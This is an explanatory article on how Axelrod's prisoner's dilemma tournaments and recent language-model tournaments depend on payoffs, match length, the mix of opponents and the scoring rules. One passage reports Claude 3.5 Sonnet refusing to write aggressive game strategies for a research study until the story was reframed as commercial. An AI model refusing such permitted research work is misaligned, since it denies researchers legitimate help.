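# How the results of language-model tournaments depend on game length, errors, payoffs and the population

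## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and two kinds of language-model tournament

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about two prisoners to explain their idea to psychologists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts.

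Since around 1980 researchers have also used the game for tournaments, in which computer programs play it repeatedly against one another and the organiser compares their scores. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the best-known ones. More recently the entrants have included large language models (the text-producing programs behind systems such as ChatGPT) and strategies that such models wrote. The organisers want to know which models do well in competition, and whether a population of them would drift towards cooperation or conflict. Their results depend a good deal on how they design the tournament.

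### The game and its payoffs

Four numbers define one round. Most of the tournaments use the values that Axelrod used:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and "sucker", and each cell gives the player's own points. A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S. Defecting scores more than cooperating against a cooperator, because T exceeds R, and against a defector, because P exceeds S. So two players who each try to maximize their own score will both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

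For the repeated game, researchers usually add the condition 2R > T + S, which ensures that two players earn more by always cooperating than by taking turns defecting while the other cooperates. Taking turns would give each player an average of (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 points a round, less than the R of 3 from mutual cooperation. If T were 7, taking turns would average 3.5, and mutual cooperation would no longer be the best the pair could do together. The Stanford entry also allows 2R = T + S, while *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which reports another tournament between models and classic strategies, uses the strict inequality with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

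The order of the payoffs determines what a self-interested player does in a single round. A tournament adds up points over many rounds and opponents, so the sizes of the gaps between payoffs also matter.

In a repeated game, a player can answer a defection by defecting later. How much this helps cooperation depends on what the players know about when the match ends. If both know that it lasts exactly 100 rounds, both defect in round 100, because no later round remains for punishment. Both can foresee this, so nothing they do in round 99 affects round 100, and they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it works whenever both players know an upper limit on the match's length. People mostly don't follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long matches of known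 and unknown length in much the same way, except in the last few rounds.

The usual way to get around this argument is to end the match at random. After each round, the match stops with a fixed termination probability p and otherwise continues, with continuation probability δ = 1 − p. The average match lasts 1/p rounds, which is ten rounds when p is 0.10 and four when p is 0.25. Researchers call the prospect of further rounds "the shadow of the future".

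### Some classic strategies

A strategy in the repeated game is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of the match. Five strategies come up often. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Grim Trigger cooperates until the opponent first defects, then defects in every later round. Win-Stay Lose-Shift, also known as Pavlov, cooperates in the first round, then repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. Generous Tit for Tat plays like Tit for Tat but cooperates after some fraction of the opponent's defections. Always Defect defects in every round.

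Authors differ on what fraction of defections Generous Tit for Tat should forgive. The Stanford entry uses a formula from Per Molander's 1985 work for how generous the strategy can be before stingier rivals profit from it. The limit is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, these are 1/3 and 1/2, so the limit is 1/3. The entry gives 25%, which does not follow from its formula. Some tournament organisers simply pick a number, so two entrants called Generous Tit for Tat may not be the same strategy.

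In a ten-round match, two Tit for Tat players cooperate throughout and score 30 points each, while two Always Defect players score 10 each. When Tit for Tat meets Always Defect, it loses the first round 0 to 5, and then both defect for the remaining nine rounds. Tit for Tat finishes with 9 points and Always Defect with 14.

### Three things called an outcome

People who report on tournaments use words like "winner" and "success" for measurements that can rank players differently. Take a field of two Tit for Tat players and two Always Defect players, each of whom plays the other three for ten rounds. Each Tit for Tat player scores 30 + 9 + 9 = 48 points, and each Always Defect player scores 14 + 14 + 10 = 38. Tit for Tat therefore ranks higher by total score, even though it never outscored an opponent in a match. This ranking comes from a round-robin and holds only for this field.

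An organiser may also use the scores to choose who plays next. High-scoring types gain copies, low-scoring types lose them, and the new population plays again. After some number of generations, the organiser counts the remaining players of each type. Each type's share of the survivors depends on the scores, the rule for converting scores into copies, and when the count is made. In a small population it also depends on rounding, since no type can have 2.3 copies. The opponents change over the generations too, so a strategy that exploits weak players does well only while some of them remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says more generally that success in the evolutionary game requires doing well with other successful strategies.

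The remaining measurement, the frequency of fixation, applies when replacement itself involves chance. In a Moran process, for instance, one player at a time is copied, with a probability proportional to its score, and the copy replaces a player drawn at random. The process stops at fixation, when one type makes up the whole population. In the field of four, the first player copied is a Tit for Tat player with probability 96/172, or 56%, and an Always Defect player with probability 44%, so a single run could easily end with four defectors. The organiser therefore repeats the run many times and reports how often each type took over. This frequency needs comparing with the neutral baseline, which is the frequency expected if scores made no difference and equals the type's starting share (here one half). A fixation frequency of 70% means that seven runs in ten ended with that type alone, not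 that 70% of the players in a population are of that type.

### Models that choose each move

Most of the evidence on language models comes from two designs, which use the model at different points. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had the models choose each move during the match. Before each move, the model received a prompt with the rules and payoffs, the termination probability, and the moves both sides had made against each other, up to a maximum of 20. The prompt instructed the model to maximise its total score and to give its reasoning followed by a single letter, C or D. Every model got the same wording, and none had any memory of other matches. Payne and Alloui-Cros disclosed the termination probability to see how models reason with known parameters, which is a separate skill from working out the parameters.

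A match ended by chance or at a cap of 30 rounds. About 4.7% of matches would reach the cap at p = 0.10, and almost none would at the higher values. The listed prompt contents do not include the cap. A known upper limit would have weakened the case for cooperating.

The field contained ten classic strategies. Four of them are Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger, Win-Stay Lose-Shift and a Generous Tit for Tat that forgives 10% of defections. The other six were:

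- Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects first and then copies.
- Alternator, which cooperates and defects in turn.
- Random, which picks either move with equal chance.
- Gradual, which answers a defection with as many defections as the opponent has made so far, followed by two rounds of cooperation.
- Prober, which opens with cooperate, defect, cooperate, and goes on defecting if the opponent hit back.
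- Bayesian, which keeps a running estimate of whether it faces Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger, Always Cooperate or Always Defect, and plays the best reply to the likeliest.

Always Defect was not itself an entrant, a gap worth remembering when anyone describes this field as harsh or mild.

One model from OpenAI and one from Google joined the ten. With two copies of each type this made 24 players and 276 matches in a round-robin. Payne and Alloui-Cros called each round-robin a phase and ran five phases per tournament. Between phases they rebuilt the population at the same size, giving more copies to types whose points per move stood well above the average. There were seven tournaments:

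| Tournament | Language models | p | Players at the start | Model decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic models | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.10 | 24 | 4,229 |
| Basic models | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.25 | 24 | 1,800 |
| Advanced models | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 24 | 5,290 |
| Advanced models | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 | 24 | 1,729 |
| Near one-shot | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75 | 24 | 1,572 |
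| Mutation | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 24 | 4,974 |
| Three-model "showdown" | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.10 | 20 | 12,355 |

In the mutation tournament, the organisers put a Random player back into the population at every phase. Nearly all the classic strategies were dropped for the showdown, which began with four copies each of Bayesian, Random and the three models.

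The models made 31,949 decisions in total, each with a written reason. This was enough data for Payne and Alloui-Cros to work out how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible results of the previous round. They call these four frequencies the model's "strategic fingerprint". There is much less data on which type survives, because each combination of settings ran only once, and the thousands of moves inside a tournament share one history of who met whom and who died out early.

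No tournament in the series altered a move after a player had chosen it, so there was no noise in the sense of errors, although Payne and Alloui-Cros sometimes describe the Random player as noise. The prompts were identical, but the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, may have differed between models. Payne and Alloui-Cros set it to 0.7 for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku and left Gemini at its default.

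### Models that write a strategy in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked language models for a whole strategy before any match began. ChatGPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet first described a strategy in ordinary English, and ChatGPT-4o then turned the description into a Python function that reads the history of the match and returns a move. The researchers checked the code for safety and repaired bugs where the intention was clear. Otherwise, they discarded the strategy and generated another. The programs then played matches of 1,000 rounds each, with no language model involved.

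Their main reason was that models are poor at choosing single moves. They cite 2024 work by Caoyun Fan and colleagues in which models failed to notice patterns as simple as an opponent copying them. Users can also read and test a written strategy before using it. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who applied the method to games for larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, add that asking a model once instead of every round makes populations of hundreds practical. However, the strategy can adapt only in ways its code provides for. The two designs therefore test somewhat different abilities, and a model might be good at planning for an opponent it has never met but bad at working out what its current opponent is doing, or the reverse.

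In each request, Willis and colleagues specified an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude and used one of three prompt styles. In the Default style, they described the game in the language of game theory and asked for a strategy with the required attitude. In Refine, they had the model list criticisms of its Default strategy and then rewrite the strategy to address them. In Prose, they presented the game as a story, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and asked for a plan before revealing the game and having the model convert the plan into a strategy for it. They collected 25 strategies for every combination of attitude, style and model, for a total of 450.

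One of the Prose stories was originally about academic scientists who could share or hide their findings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. When the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering, the refusals stopped. So the framing of a request can affect whether an aggressive strategy gets into the tournament. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* similarly warns that, in the move-by-move design, a prompt that praised defection would probably produce heavily biased data.

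The players in the evolving populations were what Willis and colleagues call attitude-agents. For each match, an attitude-agent draws a strategy at random from the 25 that the model wrote for its attitude, as if a user had requested a new one. The researchers chose this design to prevent selection among strategies with the same attitude. If each player kept one strategy, a single very successful aggressive program could spread and make aggression in general look strong. With attitude-agents, selection acts on all 25 strategies as a group, so the result reflects what the prompt typically produces.

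Willis and colleagues started each population with 12 attitude-agents, either 4 of each attitude or 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative and 2 neutral. All the agents played each other (66 matches), then a copy of one replaced another under the Moran process, and this repeated until only one attitude remained. They ran 100 such processes for each condition, with and without a 10% chance that a chosen move turned into its opposite. If payoffs had no effect on copying, aggression would be expected to take over in one third of the processes that started from the balanced mix and two thirds of those that started from the biased one. They also ran round-robin tournaments without the Moran process. In some, all 75 strategies from one model and prompt style played each other, repeated 20 times. In others, the three attitude-agents played against 11 programs written by people.

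Each of these populations contained strategies written by only one model. Aggressive ChatGPT-4o strategies competed with cooperative ChatGPT-4o strategies and never met one that Claude had written. Willis and colleagues therefore compare the two models across separate populations, whereas Gemini and GPT played each other directly in the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros. If one model's populations turned aggressive more often, we still would not know which model wins when both are present.

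The designs also differ in match length. A player that defects against a cooperator in the opening round gets 5 points instead of the 3 it would have got by cooperating. Those 2 extra points raise its average score per round by 0.002 in a 1,000-round match and by 0.2 in a ten-round match.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the strategy-writing design with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and two from Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. He made two changes, though he calls the protocol identical. He raised the number of runs per condition to 500, and he had each company's own model translate its strategies into Python, whereas ChatGPT-4o had previously translated all of them. He points out that a difference between companies in the new data could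 therefore come from how their models plan or from how faithfully they turn strategies into code.

### What a designer has to fix

Anyone setting up a tournament of this kind has to decide at least the following:

- which types enter, and how many copies of each there are at the start
- how a match ends, and what the players know about it
- whether errors alter moves, and how often
- the four payoff numbers
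- the rule that turns scores into copies, and when to stop applying it
- whether the model picks moves or writes strategies, and the exact wording of the request
- how many times to repeat the whole thing

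## How the other entrants decided Axelrod's tournaments

In a round-robin, an entrant's final score is the average of its scores against each opponent, weighted by how common that opponent is. Let a(i, j) be the average score of strategy i in a match against strategy j, and let w(j) be the share of i's matches that it plays against j. Then:

score of i = the sum, over every j in the field, of w(j) × a(i, j)

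The pairwise scores a(i, j) depend on the two programs and the rules of the match, while the weights depend on which other programs have entered. Adding or removing entrants can therefore change the ranking even though every program plays as it did before.

The gap between the scores of strategies i and k is the sum, over all opponents j, of w(j) × [a(i, j) − a(k, j)]. An opponent against which i and k score the same doesn't affect which of them finishes higher, so one or two opponents against which their scores differ widely can decide the order.

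Suppose Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit for Tat play ten-round matches against each other and against copies of themselves. A fourth strategy, Tit for Two Tats, then joins. It defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row.

| | Against Always Cooperate | Against Always Defect | Against Tit for Tat | Total, field of three | Against Tit for Two Tats | Total, field of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
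| Always Cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Always Defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | **74** | 18 | 92 |
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 69 | 30 | **99** |
| Tit for Two Tats | 30 | 8 | 30 | – | 30 | 98 |

Always Defect wins the field of three because it scores 50 points against Always Cooperate. Adding the newcomer puts Tit for Tat first, because Tit for Tat scores 30 points against it and Always Defect scores only 18.

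### The first tournament and its kingmakers

Axelrod (1984) describes his two tournaments in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. For the first, he recruited mostly people who had published on game theory. He received 14 entries and added a program called Random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, and Axelrod ran the round-robin five times to get more stable scores. Tit for Tat, which Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto had submitted, won with an average of 504 points per match. Two programs that cooperated throughout a match would each score 600.

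The top eight entries were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that is never the first to defect, except possibly in the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Since the nice programs all scored about 600 against each other, their order depended on how they did against the remaining seven entries. Axelrod found that two of the seven largely determined that order while doing poorly themselves, so he called them kingmakers.

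The more important kingmaker was Leslie Downing's program. It estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate in response to cooperation and to defection, then chose the move with the best long-run prospects. It initially assumed that opponents would not respond to its moves, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit for Tat and the runner-up, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, reacted in a way that led it to estimate that cooperating would score better. The other six nice programs did not, and they scored worse against it.

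Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprint the full table of pairwise scores. (This Rapoport is Amnon, not the Anatol who entered Tit for Tat.) They name Jim Graaskamp's program as the other kingmaker. With the table it is easy to take either program out and work out the averages again, as the last two columns here do:

| Entry | Against Downing | Against Graaskamp | Average as played | Average without Downing | Average without either |
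|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 597 | 597 | **504** | 498 | 490 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 601 | 310 | 500 | 493 | 507 |
| Nydegger | 158 | 433 | 486 | **509** | **515** |
| Grofman | 309 | 376 | 482 | 495 | 504 |
| Shubik | 271 | 348 | 481 | 496 | 507 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 200 | 319 | 478 | 498 | 511 |
| Friedman | 207 | 307 | 473 | 493 | 507 |
| Davis | 194 | 307 | 472 | 492 | 506 |

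Nydegger's program would have won comfortably without Downing's in the tournament, and Tit for Tat would have come last of the eight without either kingmaker. Tit for Tat scored poorly against programs that didn't respond to its moves. Against Random it scored 441 points, while Friedman's program, Grim Trigger, scored 598.

The winner also depended on which programs were not entered. Axelrod had sent prospective contestants a sample program that played Tit for Two Tats, and it would have won the tournament if anyone had entered it. Look Ahead, which had won a preliminary tournament that most contestants had read about, would also have won. Downing's program came tenth, but it would have won by a large margin if it had started out assuming that opponents were responsive. Axelrod concluded from this that the experts had been too competitive and not forgiving enough. He ran a second tournament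 because, he wrote, a strategy's effectiveness depends on the strategies it meets.

Nobody can rerun the first tournament exactly, because all of its code is lost. The maintainers of Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies for the repeated game, rebuilt the entries from the descriptions in Axelrod's 1980 paper. They rebuilt Graaskamp's last, and Axelrod had not described it rigorously. In Un peu de math's *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019), the rebuilt programs played the tournament 500 times. Bernard Grofman's program won, and Tit for Tat came eighth. Grofman's program cooperates twice, then copies its opponent's previous move for five rounds. After that, it always cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and cooperates with probability 2/7 if they didn't.

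The blog suggests that the rebuilt strategies may differ from the originals, that Axelrod may have repeated his tournament too few times, or, less likely, that the new code has errors. The top eight are the same eight nice programs as in 1980, but in a different order. The kingmakers determined that order, and both are reconstructions, so a small mistake in how the rebuilt Downing opens a match could account for much of the reshuffling. Tit for Tat finishes eighth, and it also ranks eighth in the original scores when both kingmakers are removed, although that could be a coincidence.

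### Changing the format and the meaning of winning

Rapoport and colleagues kept the original scores but changed the tournament format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, held a round-robin in each group, and sent the three group winners to a final. They did this for all 756,756 ways of filling the groups. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0% of these tournaments, Stein and Rapoport's 24.8%, and Tit for Tat 11.0%. Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42.1% of tournaments, but won only about a quarter of those finals.

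A two-stage format also changes how much weight each kind of opponent carries. The finalists were mostly nice programs, so the final gave almost no weight to the uncooperative programs that had separated the nice ones in the original field, and very small differences decided the result. Both programs that overtook Tit for Tat scored 600 points against it to its 595. Defecting in the last two rounds would produce those scores. Each side would get 594 points from 198 rounds of mutual cooperation, then the defector would get 5 + 1 and Tit for Tat 0 + 1. In one of the finals that Rapoport and colleagues describe, Stein and Rapoport's program beat Tit for Tat and Nydegger's program by no more than a point.

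Rapoport and colleagues also ran a round-robin among only the eight nice programs. Stein and Rapoport's program won and Tit for Tat tied for last, but in the printed scores the best and worst totals differ by only five points out of about 4,790. These results show that the format can change the winner. They are weaker evidence that Tit for Tat plays badly, since the programs that beat it could identify the last round.

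Next, Rapoport and colleagues ranked the programs by how many opponents they outscored. Tit for Tat, which never outscores an opponent, fell from first to last. The new leader had finished eleventh or twelfth on points (the text and the table give different ranks). Across the whole field the two rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.10. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs the correlation was −0.45, so programs that beat more opponents tended to score fewer points. In Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin's 2012 tournament, a strategy called Extort-2 came second by matches won but eighteenth by average score, according to Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*.

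This objection is weaker than the one about format, because Axelrod told entrants to maximise their points, and someone who wanted to win matches would have written a different program. Rapoport and colleagues reply that most entrants seem to have been trying to win matches anyway. If so, Tit for Tat had an advantage over programs written by people who had misread the task.

The 2004 tournament also let competitors submit several programs. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2020) describes how a team from Southampton University won it with programs that worked together. Critics thought this broke the spirit of a game in which the prisoners can't communicate. A competitor who enters enough programs can choose some of the weights in the formula.

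Rapoport and colleagues' last objection concerns the payoffs, which alter the pairwise scores themselves. They suspected that Tit for Tat would lose with payoffs such as T = 200, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −200, because a single defection by an opponent would lose it more points than a long run of cooperation had earned. They didn't run this tournament, but they cite 2011 simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

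### The second tournament

Axelrod's second tournament had 62 entries from six countries, again with Random added. Contestants no longer knew how long a match would last. Under the rules, each round had a 0.00346 probability of being the last, for a median length of 200 rounds. In practice, Axelrod drew five lengths in advance and used them for every pair of programs. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, report that these were 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds. Axelrod's paper lists only four of them, and Knight and colleagues inferred the 156 from the average he reported.

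Tit for Tat won the second tournament too. Tit for Two Tats, which the biologist John Maynard Smith submitted this time, came twenty-fourth. All the contestants had read the report on the first tournament, including which programs would have won if they had been entered, and they drew different lessons from it. Some wrote forgiving programs, and others, expecting this, wrote programs to exploit them. David Gladstein's Tester, for instance, defects in the first round to test the opponent's response. If the opponent ever defects, Tester cooperates and then plays Tit for Tat for the rest of the game. Otherwise it cooperates twice and then defects every other round. It never defects twice in a row, so Tit for Two Tats never retaliates.

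Tester came only forty-sixth. Downing's idea had looked promising after the first tournament, but the two programs that revised it finished in the bottom half, partly because Tester exploited them too. Tit for Two Tats did better in Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament, finishing third by average score.

The Fortran programs from the second tournament still exist, unlike the first tournament's code, but the final version of the code that ran the second tournament does not. Knight and colleagues got the programs working again and played the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, which originally came third, won 31%, so it might have won in 1980 with different random numbers. It plays much like Tit for Tat, but it can break out of a run of retaliation, and it stops trying to cooperate with opponents that seem random or very uncooperative.

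The original runner-up, by Danny Champion, dropped to twelfth. The surviving code has a bug that can carry a count of cooperative moves from one match to the next. Knight and colleagues fixed the bug but don't know whether it affected the original result.

They then tested what would have happened if a few more people had entered. They worked out the result of adding every combination of one to four strategies from a set of 209 that were not in the original field, almost 79 million tournaments in all. Tit for Tat won 85% of the tournaments with one added strategy, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. They do not explain the rise from three to four.

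The 63% and the 85% measure different things, although Knight and colleagues treat the second as an increase on the first. The 63% is a share of random reruns of one field. The 85% comes from counting one winner for each of the 209 possible newcomers, and Tit for Tat was that winner in 177 cases. It is safer to say that most newcomers leave Tit for Tat in first place. No newcomer won when it was the only addition, so in the other 32 cases adding the newcomer made another of the original entrants win (Borufsen in 31 of them).

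Knight and colleagues read this result mainly as evidence about the field, which was highly cooperative, rather than as strong support for Tit for Tat. On average, the programs cooperated in 75% of rounds, and only those in the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Many contestants had written programs to resemble Tit for Tat or to cooperate with it. A member of the team writes in the blog post *A new preprint* that the field was "particularly well-suited to Tit for Tat" and that generalising from it is a mistake.

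A few newcomers change little because Axelrod's original field still carries most of the weight in the average. Four newcomers in a field of 67, for example, carry only 6%. Larger changes to the field did dislodge Tit for Tat, which came fourth when Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies. Two of the three strategies above it were more forgiving versions of Tit for Tat: Borufsen's program and a Generous Tit for Tat set at Molander's limit.

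In a tournament of all 272 strategies, where the average cooperation rate was 63%, Borufsen's strategy ranked highest among Axelrod's entrants, in sixteenth place. Tit for Tat finished below it. Researchers had trained most of the leading strategies by computer, and these did well partly by exploiting weak opponents. Their ranking depends just as much on which strategies took part, and a library of strategies that people found interesting is not a representative sample of possible players.

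### What winners have in common across many fields

A researcher can get further by varying the field many times and looking for traits that winners share. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper did this with 195 strategies and 45,686 tournaments, some of them with noise or random endings. Knight and colleagues list the five properties that the study links to success:

- Be a little envious, in the sense of caring whether the opponent is ahead.
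- Be nice when there is no noise or when the match is long.
- Answer both cooperation and defection, retaliating readily in short matches and forgiving more under noise.
- Don't be afraid of a clever strategy.
- Match the average level of cooperation in the tournament.

The study contradicts Axelrod's advice not to be envious or too clever, but it supports his advice to reciprocate and, with conditions, to be nice. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary (2025), strategies that excelled in controlled settings like Axelrod's often struggled against more varied opponents.

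According to the last property on the list, how much a strategy should cooperate depends on how much the other entrants do, which a contestant writing a program in advance has to guess. All five properties are associated with doing well across a particular collection of strategies, so a new program that has them could still do badly.

### Did Axelrod generalise from one field?

Axelrod wrote that "there is no absolutely best rule independent of the environment", and he checked how far Tit for Tat's success depended on the entries. He constructed six hypothetical versions of the second tournament, each magnifying the effect of a different type of program. Tit for Tat won five and came second in the sixth. It also stayed ahead throughout a simulation in which successful programs became more common over time. The six variants are a tougher test than adding four newcomers, because they change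 how much each program counts by a much larger amount.

No reweighting of the submitted programs can show how Tit for Tat would do against a kind of strategy that nobody sent in, and the entrants had all just read that Tit for Tat was the program to beat. Even in the first tournament, most contestants knew that it had come second in the preliminary round and first in a variant of that round. Axelrod suggested that part of Tit for Tat's success might come from other programs having been designed with it in mind. Its two victories therefore did not come from independent trials.

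This criticism is fairest when applied to Axelrod's advice. His book draws on the tournaments to advise people on situations like trade disputes and arms races, where nobody has reason to expect the mix of opponents he happened to receive. The case for not defecting first is stronger than the case for Tit for Tat in particular. Nice programs, which are never the first to defect, took the top eight places in both the first tournament and its reconstruction with different code, and 14 of the top 15 in the second tournament. But these fields included many nice programs, which raised one another's scores considerably by cooperating.

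## How opponents change the ranking of language models

The ranking of language models in a tournament depends on their opponents, as the ranking of strategies did in Axelrod's tournaments. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three fields with the same termination probability, 0.10: the ten classic strategies, the same field with a Random player put back at every phase, and the three-model showdown. GPT-4o mini finished ahead of Gemini among the classic strategies but behind it in the other two fields.

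| | Ten classic strategies | Classic strategies, Random put back | Three-model showdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copies at the start, each type** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Copies at the end** | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | – | 5 |
| Bayesian | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| **Share of all moves that were cooperative** | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 87.3% | 95.7% |
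| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 84.4% | 92.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | – | 95.8% |
| **Cooperated straight after being exploited** | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.5% | 23.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.4% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | – | 62.6% |

A player is "exploited" when it cooperates and its opponent defects. Payne and Alloui-Cros write that Gemini had four copies at the end of the tournament with Random put back, but their population table lists three, the only number that makes the row add up to 24 players.

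### How much of this could be chance

Each tournament ran once, and in the first two fields the models finished one copy apart. Their scores were also close. Among the classic strategies, GPT-4o mini averaged 2.803 points per move and Gemini 2.793, ranking sixth and seventh of the 12 types. With Random put back, Gemini ranked seventh again with 2.825 and GPT-4o mini eighth with 2.745.

The two tournaments with classic strategies began with the same 24 players and the same rules, so their first phases accidentally replicate each other. The population tables show that after this phase Bayesian went from two copies to four in one tournament and stayed at two in the other. In the tournament with Random put back, Gemini gained its third copy after the first phase and had three from then on. It therefore earned the extra copy in matches played before the organisers had put any Random player back.

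The other replication is in the showdown, where phases 2 and 3 had identical populations of five copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini and Bayesian, four of Claude and one of Random. The population stayed the same after phase 2, but GPT-4o mini lost two copies after phase 3. If the organisers had taken their final count at phase 3, GPT-4o mini would have tied with Gemini and finished ahead of Claude. Chance differences in play, which the survival rule rounds to whole copies, were enough to change the order.

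Putting Random back also changed the field less than it might seem. Random survived until phase 4 in the ordinary tournament, and the number of its copies, summed over the five phases, was six in both tournaments. GPT-4o mini played 14 matches against Random in the ordinary tournament and 12 in the second, where the organisers kept putting Random back. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute the models' greater forgiveness in the second tournament to a random player always being present. GPT-4o mini doesn't fit this explanation well, because it forgave more while meeting Random less often.

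The showdown is a better test because the mix of opponents was different. At the start, 11 of each Gemini player's 19 opponents were language models, compared with 3 of 23 when it played among the classic strategies. The showdown also ended with a larger gap, with six copies of Gemini to three of GPT-4o mini.

Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute GPT-4o mini's losses to its forgiving play, which more ruthless opponents exploited. But Claude forgave even more often and finished with five copies, and they say its sociable play worked well. Forgiveness may have helped Claude and hurt GPT-4o mini, depending on how each did against particular opponents. Showing this would require the scores for every pair, which they don't report for the showdown.

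### New weights or new behaviour

When the field changed in Axelrod's tournaments, only the weights in the average changed, because the programs themselves were fixed. A language model that chooses each move could also start playing differently against the same opponent. This might happen if its prompt described the other entrants, for example, or if it remembered earlier matches. Let w and a be the weights and pairwise scores in the old field, and w′ and a′ those in the new one. Then:

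change in the score of i = the sum, over every j, of [w′(j) − w(j)] × a(i, j), plus the sum, over every j, of w′(j) × [a′(i, j) − a(i, j)]

The first sum is the effect of meeting different opponents. The second is the effect of playing differently against each of them. (If two language models meet, a change in either one's play can alter the pairwise score.)

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that Gemini changed its behaviour in the showdown, cooperating more because it recognised that its opponents were not simple automatons. However, the prompt contained nothing about the rest of the field, and the models had no memory of other matches, so the same match history should have produced the same mix of moves in all three fields unless a company altered its model between tournaments. Gemini could still respond to an opponent's moves during a match, as Tit for Tat can, but the pairwise scores already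 include such responses.

A higher cooperation rate doesn't show that a player has changed its rule. The cooperative programs that ChatGPT-4o wrote for Willis and colleagues were all fixed Python code, yet they cooperated in virtually every round against one another and in only 37% of rounds against aggressive programs. Gemini's rise from 85% to 93% could likewise come from meeting opponents that cooperated more.

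How often a model cooperates after being exploited seems like better evidence because it holds the previous round constant, though not the earlier ones. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* that the models in these tournaments saw up to 20 past rounds, so the percentages are averages over many different histories, not the models' actual strategies.

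In their own experiments, they asked GPT-5 for its next move after it had just been exploited, and varied what had happened one round earlier. GPT-5 cooperated in none of 50 trials when both players had cooperated in that earlier round, but in 46 of 50 when it had exploited the opponent. GPT-5 would therefore look more forgiving in a field where players often traded defections back and forth, even if its rule stayed the same.

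To tell whether a ranking changed because the models played differently or only because the mix of opponents changed, a researcher needs the score per move for every pair of entrants in both fields, from repeated runs. Weighting the old pairwise scores by each opponent's share of the new field, and taking scores against newcomers from the new field, gives the ranking that would result if nobody played differently. If this matches the new ranking, the researcher need not assume that the models adapted. If it doesn't, the researcher can look for pairs whose scores changed by more than they vary between repeated runs. A more direct check is to give a model the same match histories under both conditions, many times each, and compare its moves.

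Payne and Alloui-Cros have published their move-by-move logs, so anyone can compute the pairwise scores, but with only one run per field it is hard to tell how much those scores vary by chance. The few head-to-head scores in their paper are totals per match, which also depend on how long the matches lasted. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 37.65 points in its 20 matches against Win-Stay Lose-Shift, while cooperating 79% of the time. Scoring that many points would have taken 11 rounds even if its opponent had always cooperated, and the expected match length was under ten.

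### Tournaments between inferred strategies

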